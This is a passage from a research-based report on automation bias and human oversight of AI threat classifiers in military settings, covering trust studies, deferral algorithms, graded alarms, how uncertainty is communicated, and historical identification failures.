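Workload had a similar effect in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study of 17 US Army aviators for the Army's aeromedical laboratory. The aviators handled four computer tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources. When their performance dropped, a prompt suggested handing a task to automation. They followed the prompts more often when they felt busier. But they also scored higher when they used more automation, so the study doesn't show that busy people accept help they should refuse.

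Shared responsibility can also weaken checking, because each person may assume that someone else will catch the error. Suppose a careful operator misses 20 percent of false alerts. A second, equally careful person working independently would cut that to 4 percent. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses half, 25 percent get through, which is worse than one careful person alone. In a 2000 flight simulation study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions.

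Sometimes the organisation causes the over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not the operator. Horowitz and Kahn cite the 2003 Patriot missile accidents, in which crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

### Deferring to random advice

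*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the most dramatic evidence of over-reliance. Participants played a drone operator, after the experimenters reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

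The robot told participants that it was fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67 percent of the time in an online one with 423. They reversed the decision to fire or hold fire about as often. In the laboratory, participants' first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

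People who changed their identification when the robot disagreed had been less confident in their first answer than people who kept theirs (an average of 49 percent versus 66 percent in the laboratory). The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their identifications in 68 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 percent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text.

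Participants had some reason to give way to the robot. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Suppose a participant is right 65 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, she should expect the robot to be right in about two thirds of their disagreements. Giving way is reasonable if her belief is correct, but she has no evidence for the 80 percent figure.

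Agreement also misled people. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, although its agreement was worthless as evidence. An operator whose first impression matches the classifier's label may also become more confident, with just as little justification if both relied on the same picture.

None of these participants were recruited as soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. But it shares an important feature with a harbour watch, in that the operator often never learns who was right.

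### Why people reject good advice

Engineers usually set alarm thresholds low so that the system misses few dangerous events. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes, most alarms then turn out to be false, and people respond to them more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. In the harbour example, 50 of the 59 alerts are false, so an operator would soon learn to expect each alert to be a fisherman.

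A single error can also do lasting damage to an operator's trust. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people tend to expect automation to be perfect, so they give its errors too much weight and underestimate how reliable it is. Errors on targets the operator considers easy may do the most damage. Madhavan and Wiegmann suggested in 2007 that such errors reduce trust.

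If a classifier mistakes a ferry for an attack boat, an operator has less reason to doubt its judgement of harder cases than if a colleague had made the same mistake. What is hard for a person may be easy for a program, and the reverse. A classifier that misidentifies an oddly painted ferry might still judge a boat's course at night better than any sailor. The operator should ask what the failed case had in common with the present one.

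Operators are sometimes right to distrust a classifier. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an estimate by Wickens and Dixon that an aid correct less than about 70 to 75 percent of the time may be worse than no aid.

Operators also compare the system with themselves. *Understanding Is Key* reports that those who are more confident in their own abilities than in the automation tend to do the task by hand. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Skilled people should change their answers less often, so the difference is partly good judgement. Self-confidence leads to under-reliance when it comes from conditions that no longer hold, such as years of recognising boats in daylight.

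Trust also depends on the kind of advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants readily questioned a robot's moral advice, and one called it "useful for intel". Holbrook's participants, who received advice on what a picture had shown, deferred to it in most disagreements. An operator may therefore insist on deciding whether to fire but accept without question the label that decision depends on.

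### Studies of military operators

Few experiments have tested people who use threat classifiers in their jobs. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI focus directly on trust between people and machines.

*What is Human in Judgment?* has the largest military sample here, 236 West Point cadets, and compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8 percent of following it and civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

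Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would mean that cadets under-relied as much as civilians. This figure is probably an artefact, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The paper describes the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, and cadets received AI advice in only about 520 easy rounds in total (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and advice in 44 percent of them). The civilian numbers match in the same way.

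The cadets' lower rate of over-reliance may not come from military training. They also knew more about AI than the civilians and took the survey in 2025, three years after them. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time, while the civilians were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Wilson, Long and colleagues tested 22 US Army drone operators in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022). Each operator spent an hour in a simulator searching for a person in a busy area, while a target identification system reported armoured vehicles for the operator to verify. The system was 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent for the rest. The two groups gave it about the same scores on standard trust questionnaires.

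The researchers had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment and they tested 22, in two groups of 11. Groups of that size can reliably reveal only a very large difference. On a separate question, operators with the better system were more inclined to believe it over themselves when they were unsure. The most tired operators also distinguished most sharply between the good system and the poor one, which is surprising because tired people might be expected to lean on any system. That result is only a lead for further research, because it comes from splitting 22 people by both accuracy and fatigue.

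The 17 aviators likewise used automation about as much when it was 70 percent reliable as when it was 90 percent reliable, and their stated trust did not predict how much they used it. Their trials lasted only five minutes, which may be too short to notice the difference, though the less reliable automation made three times as many errors. If professionals can miss a difference that large in five minutes or even an hour, a navy shouldn't count on its operators to discover a classifier's error rate for themselves.

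### False alarms and misses

An operator can trust a classifier's alerts without trusting its silence, or the reverse. Researchers call acting on alerts "compliance". *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses "reliance" more narrowly than usual, to mean treating the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well. After false alarms, the operator has reason to ignore the next alert. If the classifier misses a threat, she has reason to watch the boats that trigger no alert, which leaves less time for those that do.

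She is also more likely to notice a false alarm than a miss. After a false alarm, she looks through the camera and sees a man hauling nets. She may see nothing unusual after a miss unless the boat attacks, and an attacker who turns back leaves no trace. Her trust in alerts can therefore fall within a week, while her trust in silence may stay unjustifiably high for years.

Experiments disagree about whether missed targets or false alarms do more harm. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) had 140 students and online workers look for tanks in computer-generated grassland. For some people the system left tanks unmarked, and for others it marked houses as tanks. False marks hurt performance more. They draw the eye to the wrong place, whereas a missing mark leaves the searcher no worse off than having no aid. Trust ratings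 changed less than performance, so people may not have noticed how much the errors affected them.

By contrast, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses do. The consequences of each error may explain some of the disagreement, since a false alarm briefly interrupts a pharmacist, while a miss can lead to a patient receiving the wrong drug.

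In the mine-hunting study, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) varied the aid's balance of false alarms and misses while keeping it right 83 percent of the time. At one setting, it raised false alarms on 12 percent of the images without mines and missed 22 percent of the mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24 percent and missed 10 percent. Students trusted the aid about equally at both settings. At the second, they were worse at telling mines from clutter than they had been unaided after practice.

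Trust may have held up because half of the images contained a mine, so about 79 percent of the alerts were right even at the second setting. If only 1 image in 100 contained a mine, under 4 percent of the alerts at that setting would be right. Experiments in which threats are common can't reproduce the stream of false alerts that leads real operators to stop responding.

### Why people miss rare threats

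Rarity causes people to miss more targets, even without a classifier. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

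*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one and may also give up the search sooner, but their eyesight does not get worse.

Demanding more evidence is partly rational. Suppose an operator correctly judges 84 percent of attackers and 84 percent of harmless boats when the two are equally common, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 2. To make as few errors as possible, she should report an attack only when the evidence favours it by more than

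(1 − p) / p

where p is the share of boats that are attacking. At 50 percent, the ratio is 1. At 1 percent it is 99, and with that threshold she would miss about 90 percent of attackers while raising almost no false alarms. She would make very few errors, but most would be the kind that sinks ships. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1 again. An operator who has absorbed the base rate but not the stakes will therefore let attackers through.

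Classifier alerts help because attackers are much more common among boats that trigger an alert than among those that don't. But in the harbour example, only about one alert in 22 is real. After 20 flagged boats in a row turn out to be harmless, the operator may well start to treat an alert as a sign that a boat is safe.

Feedback can strengthen the effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when told after each trial whether they were right, because nearly all the feedback confirmed that no target was present. A harbour operator gets similar feedback each time a suspicious boat turns out to be a fishing boat. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead began to count milder cases as targets.

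One remedy that worked in experiments was a short burst of trials with many targets and full feedback. People remained readier to report targets when they returned to the ordinary task. A harbour could do the same with recorded or simulated attack runs at the start of a watch, but operators would then raise more false alarms.

### Does a human check make the system safe?

Armed forces often answer worries about AI targeting by saying that a human makes the final decision, as Admiral Cooper did about Maven. The Fort Sill figures give a rough idea of how much protection this gives. If the harbour operator accepted 27 percent of false alerts and rejected 13 percent of real ones, she would cut the 50 false alerts to about 14 and lose about one of the nine real ones. She would remove most of the errors but still accept more false alerts than real ones. The figures come from students looking at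 slides, so they are a poor guide to the exact numbers. But whatever the numbers, an operator who only checks alerts will miss the attacker that triggered none.

A real operator's performance depends first on time. A fast boat leaves her about nine minutes. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can check two boats that appear together, but she would have to approve a third without a proper check. A commander who wants every alert checked has to limit the number of alerts or add people.

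She also needs information that the classifier did not use. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of an image to compare with the robot's assessment, and most deferred to the robot. In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, the picture completely hid one of the three identifying features, so nobody could check the advice by eye. A harbour operator who sees only the classifier's box around the boat has a similar problem, unless she can call the boat by radio or talk to a patrol crew.

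Finally, the operator needs the authority to stop an alert from leading to an attack when the evidence is too weak, without having to prove that the classifier is wrong. Small details of procedure can take this authority away. If rejecting an alert requires a written explanation and accepting one takes a single click, a tired operator will accept more of them. She will also accept more if her superiors punish a missed attack but never ask about a boat that she wrongly passed on as hostile.

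A navy can tell whether its human check works by looking at what operators do. Most alerts in the harbour example are false, so an operator who approves nearly all of them is not checking them. The navy can also test operators in exercises that include known false alerts and staged attackers, some of which the system is deliberately set not to mark.

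## How should an uncertain alert reach the operator and the commander?

Designers must decide which uncertain cases to send to the operator, how many to send, in what form, whether to include the classifier's tentative answer, and what else the message should contain. The operator must then pass the alert to the commander and explain how uncertain it is.

### Which cases go to a person

The simplest rule is to alert the operator to every boat whose top score is below a fixed cut-off, such as 80 percent. But this rule uses only the classifier's score, and the operator may be no better than the classifier at identifying a boat in a hazy picture.

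"Learning to defer" takes both into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. The classifier h names a class, and the "rejector" r is 1 if the case goes to a human expert and 0 if the classifier answers. If y is the true class and m is the expert's answer, training looks for the lowest average of

(1 − r) × [h ≠ y] + r × [m ≠ y]

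Each bracket equals 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The best rule is then to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. Chow's rule for abstaining is the special case in which the penalty for deferring is always the same.

Suppose the classifier gives a boat in haze a top score of 45 percent, and past records show that operators identify about 40 percent of such boats correctly. A cut-off of 80 percent would send the boat to the operator, but learning to defer would leave it with the classifier. If a boat with an odd hull scores 85 percent and operators get such boats right 95 percent of the time, only learning to defer would send it to the operator. Neither guess is good enough for the boat in haze. The crew needs a closer look, but the basic objective of learning to defer covers only the choice between the classifier's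 guess and the operator's.

Training the classifier and the rejector together also lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple classifier trained alone to fit both groups fits neither, while one trained with the rejector fits the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. The drawback for a navy is that such a classifier would do badly when the expert was busy or absent.

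The method needs examples for which engineers know both the truth and what the expert decided. A harbour has almost no such examples of attack runs. If operators correctly identified 40 of 50 staged attacks, their true hit rate could still be from about 67 to 89 percent. The objective above also weights every error equally. Mozannar and Sontag allow for different weights, but the staff would have to set them.

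People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore feed the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers into the deferral rule. This beat ordinary learning to defer on three tasks with simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead tracks how much work the person has already done, and sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases sent to them.

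At the harbour, nobody learns whether the operator was right quickly enough to keep such a record of her accuracy. The remedy would also be odd for a military watch, because if her accuracy dropped at four in the morning, the system would send her fewer boats and leave more to the classifier, when it would be more sensible to relieve her.

### How many alerts a crew can check

In the boat example, the 45 flagged alerts contain two attackers. If a check takes four minutes, checking all of them takes three hours, or 90 minutes per attacker found. Checking the 14 confident alerts takes 56 minutes and finds seven attackers, or eight minutes per attacker.

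If the 1,000 boats arrive over ten hours, all 59 alerts together take up about 39 percent of one operator's time. That sounds comfortable, but alerts bunch. When they arrive at random and each check takes S minutes, the average wait before a check begins is

ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the operator's time that checks take up. At 39 percent, the average wait is 1.3 minutes. If traffic doubles when the fishing fleet comes home, ρ rises to 79 percent and the wait to 7.4 minutes. Adding four minutes for the check itself makes more than 11 minutes, and a fast boat arrives in nine.

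It would be better for the operator to sort alerts by both the chance of attack and the time each boat needs to reach the harbour than to always take confident alerts first. If confident alerts always came first, they would wait about two minutes on average in the busy period, but flagged alerts would wait nine. A fast attacker whose alert was flagged could then arrive before anyone looked at the alert.

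Lloyd's Register, which sets and checks safety standards for ships, analysed more than 40 million alarm events on 11 vessels and found that alarm systems routinely produce more alarms than crews can handle, disrupt their rest and erode trust. A classifier's flags would add to this load.

One way to limit the workload is to cap the share of cases sent to people. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that sorts wildlife photographs by whether they contain an animal. It defers to a person when its score falls between two cut-offs, chosen to give the highest accuracy within a limit on deferrals. At a deferral rate of 1 percent, people would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which Bondi and colleagues estimate would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. The 302-hour figure assumes ten seconds for every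 image, but they also say that an easy image takes about one second. If only the deferred images took ten seconds and the rest took one, a full review would take about 33 hours, which reduces the saving from about a hundredfold to roughly elevenfold.

A fixed cap ignores how busy the crew is at the moment. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the best cut-off depends on the current backlog. If h is the classifier's accuracy at a given confidence level and c the cost of a wrong answer, the system should defer when

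c × (1 − h) > M

where M is the cost of adding one more case to the queue. M includes the expert's time and the delay to every case behind this one. In their simulations, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts cleared each case before the next arrived, and a large difference when they fell behind. They assume that the expert is always right, which no harbour operator is.

An enemy could exploit a rule that raises the threshold for alerting the operator to a boat as the queue grows. A dozen harmless boats that look suspicious would lengthen the queue and make it easier for the real attacker to pass unchecked. The staff could guard against this by keeping the threshold the same for boats near a valuable ship, however long the queue, and by calling in a second operator when the queue reaches a set length.

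### Binary and graded alarms

A binary alarm is either on or off. A graded alarm, which researchers call a "likelihood alarm", also has a lower level, usually yellow or amber, for cases that are less likely to be real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the idea in 1988 and found that such alarms could help people divide their attention between two tasks without adding to their workload. In the harbour, a confident alert could be red and a flagged one amber.

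*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, gives the fullest figures. In the study, 44 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not inspect it. The three versions of the alarm system detected faults equally well, and each raised 68 alerts.

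| System | Level | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with a four-stage alarm and the most with a binary alarm. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs, as students did not miss significantly fewer faults.

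Because a missed fault and an unnecessary repair lost the same number of points, acting on an alert was worthwhile only if it was more than 50 percent likely to be real. So the students were right to ignore yellow warnings, even though about six of the 34 yellow warnings in the four-stage system signalled real faults. By this standard the fourth stage added no useful information, since acting on an amber alert and ignoring it were equally good on average. The stage seems to have helped by making it clearer which warnings to ignore. Wiczorek and colleagues suspect that the students treated yellow as green.

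If "amber" means "probably nothing", operators at the harbour will learn to ignore amber alerts, including those for the two attackers among the flagged boats. The amber level therefore needs its own action that is easy enough to be worth taking every time, such as zooming in the camera or calling the boat by radio.

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that letting students compare alerts with the raw data improved their decisions about alerts from both binary and graded alarms. It worsened performance on their other task only with the binary alarm. The graded alarm combined with the option to check gave the best results. When checking was impossible, students answered 99 percent of the graded alarm's red alerts and 31 percent of its yellow ones, compared with about 70 percent of binary alarms.

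*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) likewise found that people with graded alarms may respond less often overall but more often to true alarms, especially when they are busy. But in a dissertation on cockpit traffic displays, Colcombe found that a third alert level did not offset the harm that extra false alarms did to pilots' other tasks.

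A small recent experiment even found graded alarms to be worse than binary ones when the aid was most accurate. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had students search X-ray images of baggage for weapons with an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The binary alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe". At 70 and 80 percent, results with the two alarms did not differ significantly. At 90 percent, students with the graded alarm had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.87, well below the 2.56 that the aid achieved alone, while those with the binary alarm did slightly better than the aid.

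One possible reason is that an accurate aid leaves people little to correct, and words like "possible" prompt them to try anyway. But each accuracy level had only six students. Zhou also excluded three of the 21 people recruited and explained only one of the exclusions. The result is too weak to rule out a graded display, but it is a reason to test one with the actual crew.

Colours also hide differences that numbers would show. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails from a list ranked by an AI. Some saw decimal scores and others saw traffic lights. The AI ranked the right reply second on two of the ten emails. On the first, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, and the right reply got a red light. 51 of 53 people with numbers chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 with lights.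 On the second, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both replies got a yellow light. People with lights did better on this email, by 45 of 51 to 35 of 53, probably because nothing on the screen made the wrong reply look better.

Two emails are too few to show which display is better in general, and the emails differed in difficulty. Still, the staff should check how their display colours close calls. If a boat is scored 48 percent for "transit" and 47 percent for "attack run", two amber lights would show the uncertainty better than a green and a red.

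### Whether to show the tentative answer

When a classifier defers a case to a person, it usually still has a best guess. Bondi and colleagues tested whether people should see that guess. They showed 198 people 80 photographs on which their model had deferred, and asked whether each contained an animal. The model's guess was right on half of them. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both.

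People were right 61.9 percent of the time when they were told only that the model had deferred, and 58.4 percent when they were told nothing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message about the deferral made people expect a hard picture and concentrate more. Showing people the model's guess lowered their accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 percent, averaged over the cases with and without that message.

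Compared with no message, seeing only the model's guess lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points when the guess was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when it was right. The pictures that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. When the model was right, most people would have agreed with it anyway, so its guess corrected few errors. When it was wrong, people were already close to chance and easier to sway.

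Based on these figures, showing the model's guess would help only if the model were right on more than about 63 percent of the cases it defers. It was right on 58 percent of the full set of deferred photographs. A harbour could make the same calculation from its own records. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact result to hold for other tasks or for experts, although the two wildlife experts they tested also did better when told that the model had deferred.

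Telling people about a deferral can also backfire. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure, which can have any combination of three causes. An AI scored each cause from 0 to 100. For one group it withheld the scores likely to mislead and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results for the causes with misleading scores were:

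| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the score eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the cause was absent, or that the causes with visible scores came to mind more easily. Every clinician in that group had first ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference.

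The wildlife system withheld its only answer, while the medical system withheld one answer and showed others beside it. The harbour's screen could easily do what the medical system did. If it showed "fishing: unlikely" and "transit: possible" but left "attack run" blank, an operator might think the blank meant an attack was unlikely. The screen should display an explicit message that the boat may be attacking and that the classifier can't determine whether it is.

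The system can show the operator the measurements first, such as a boat closing at 38 knots on a steady course, and ask for her own view before it reveals the classifier's scores. This can hardly hide the classifier's tentative answer completely, because she knows that an alert means "attack run". But it takes only a few seconds and gives the commander a second opinion that the scores have not influenced. If the boat is two minutes away, she should see everything at once.

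### What the message should contain

An alert flagged as uncertain should include the reason for the doubt, because the reason determines what to do next. If haze obscures the image, a closer sensor is needed. If two classes are nearly tied, the operator needs evidence that distinguishes them. If the craft is unfamiliar to the classifier, a person should examine the image without relying on the label.

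Tomsett and colleagues argue that the system should also show the basis for its answer. In their example, a classifier identifies a vehicle, and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several kinds of vehicle the same way, so she discounts the label. But Tomsett and colleagues warn that when a vehicle is unlike anything in the training data, the explanation may be meaningless too. In that case, a plain warning that the input is unfamiliar is better than a picture with highlighted areas.

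The message also needs to include the age of the data. If radar lost a 40-knot boat two minutes ago, the boat could now be anywhere within 1.3 nautical miles of its last known position. A map symbol looks the same whether its data is two seconds or two minutes old, unless the display fades the symbol or draws a growing circle around it.

The alert should count down to the last moment when a decision can still be made, rather than to the boat's arrival. If the boat is nine minutes away, and the patrol craft needs five minutes to reach it and the commander another two to warn it or respond, someone has to send the patrol within two minutes.

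Finally, the message should name the next available check and say who can order it. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, describe giving people the means to verify an alarm as a remedy for their tendency to ignore alarms. For the harbour, a complete message might read:

> There is about a 4 in 100 chance that this vessel is on an attack run. The camera cannot identify it through the haze. Its position is 20 seconds old. It will arrive in 9 minutes. A patrol craft can reach it if sent within 2 minutes. No radio call has been made yet.

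The "4 in 100" has to come from the harbour's own records of flagged alerts, because the classifier's raw score would be much higher. If the operator doesn't answer an alert, the system should send it to a second person, and no one should treat the silence as approval.

### How doubt disappears on the way up

Suppose the operator reads the whole alert and tells the watch officer, "Possible attack boat to the south, camera's not sure." The watch officer tells the commander, "Possible attack boat to the south." Whoever keeps the log writes, "Attack boat to the south." Each person has only shortened the message, and nobody has lied. If three people each pass on a caveat 80 percent of the time, it reaches the log about half the time.

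Even documents that experts write with care can lose their expressions of uncertainty. In 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the public version of a 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons left out phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", so judgements from the classified original read like facts.

An alert can also seem better supported than it is if it reaches the commander by more than one route. Suppose the operator reports the flagged boat to the watch officer, and the same alert reaches headquarters through a shared digital map. If the commander takes these for two independent reports, she will apply the alert's likelihood ratio of 4.6 twice and arrive at an 18 percent chance of attack instead of 4 percent. Every report should therefore name its original source, so that she can see whether two reports come from the same alert.

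The meaning of the report may also change. The classifier labels a boat as moving like an attacker, but the commander wants to know what the crew intends. A summary that changes "moves like an attacker" to "intends to attack" hides an inference that no test of the classifier has covered. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) points out that people can, at least in principle, check whether a machine has identified a vehicle correctly, but can't check a prediction of enemy intent in the same way. He argues that command systems should make uncertainty visible and maintain feedback.

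### Agreed words for probability

US intelligence agencies try to preserve the degree of doubt by using fixed terms. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, gives seven bands. The harbour's cases would fall into them as follows:

| Words | Probability | Case from the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Flagged alert (4.4%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Flagged alert, no answer by radio (19%) |
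| Unlikely | 20–45% | |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Confident alert (50%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Confident alert, no answer by radio (83%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

Phrases like "almost no chance" are accurate but can be unhelpful for rare threats. A commander who hears one will probably turn to something else, even when the flagged boat is well worth a closer look. The report should therefore give a recommended action along with the probability, such as "remote chance of an attack, recommend sending the patrol".

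The directive also separates how likely something is from how much confidence the analyst has in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the sources and reasoning. It bars analysts from putting the two in the same sentence. This separation lets a report show whether an even chance reflects balanced evidence or a lack of evidence. But the word "confidence" can mislead people who work with classifiers, because "high confidence" from an analyst describes the basis of a judgement, while from a classifier it is just a high score. A navy should keep the word for one of these meanings and choose a different word for the other.

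Operators and commanders need agreed terms for uncertainty because people read the same words very differently. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped write it, had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

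A published scale doesn't fully solve this. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied how members of the public read sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which has its own scale. Readers took "very likely" to mean less likely than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. Their interpretations were more consistent and closer to the official meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words.

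An officer's choice of words can also push a commander towards firing or waiting, even if the probability they convey stays the same. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in the 1990s that "some possibility" makes people think of reasons why something might happen, while "quite uncertain" makes them think of reasons why it might not, even when both phrases suggest the same probability to them.

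Allies also define probability words differently. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent on the British scale but 20 to 45 percent on the American one. British analysts also use "realistic possibility" for 40 to 50 percent, a term the American scale lacks. The safest practice in a coalition, and probably in a single navy, is to send the number with the word.

### Logging, feedback and training

For each alert, the log should record what the classifier reported, why it raised a flag, which version and threshold were in use, what the operator saw on her screen, her own initial judgment, and what she did and when. It should also record what she told the commander, so that staff can later compare it with the original alert. Without a record of what was on her screen, an investigator can't tell whether she ignored a warning or never received it.

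The record should have a separate entry for what the boat really was, with the evidence for it. If engineers retrain the classifier on the operator's decisions as though they were always correct, every attacker she dismissed will be labeled as a harmless boat in the training data.

The staff also learn the truth mainly about boats that somebody checked. Saketos and colleagues show how this can let a mistake persist. If a few early cases make a classifier look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops sending such cases to people, and nobody discovers the mistake. Their remedy is to assume the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the results so far. With 1,000 cases to handle, five right answers out of five would count as an accuracy of only 17 percent, and 50 out of 50 as 84 percent. The system therefore keeps sending such cases to people until the record is long enough.

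Another remedy is to check a random sample of the boats that triggered no alert. In the example, there are 941 such boats, so a 5 percent sample means checking 47, which takes just over three hours. This would show whether the classifier often confuses "transit" with "fishing". It would be a poor test for missed attackers, because the one attacker among the 941 has only a 5 percent chance of being in the sample, so the navy needs staged attacks to test for those.

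Training should cover what each flag means and what to do about it. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed a larger share of needed treatments when the AI deferred than when they worked without it. The increase was 13 percentage points for clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work and 2 points for those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so experience with AI may not explain the difference. Still, ticking a box to confirm that they understood the message didn't prepare the inexperienced clinicians well enough.

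Practice with feedback is likely to work better than a briefing. Wiczorek and colleagues had students work through 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision, and then told them how often each kind of alert was real. If the harbour starts watches with recorded attack runs, it should include some that the classifier flagged, and repeat the training whenever the software changes. The commander and the watch officers should also take part, starting from the operator's spoken report instead of her screen. Each of them should write down a probability, and comparing it with the one in the original message would show where in the chain the uncertainty is lost.

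## What happened when armed forces relied on automated identification?

Armed forces have acted on automated identifications for more than forty years. In most of the well-known failures, the system was wrong and gave no indication of uncertainty, so any doubt had to come from people. In the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, by contrast, officials say that military databases carried warnings about old intelligence and that commanders bypassed them.

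### The Soviet missile warning of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the alerts. He told the BBC in 2013 that the system rated the alerts' reliability as "highest".

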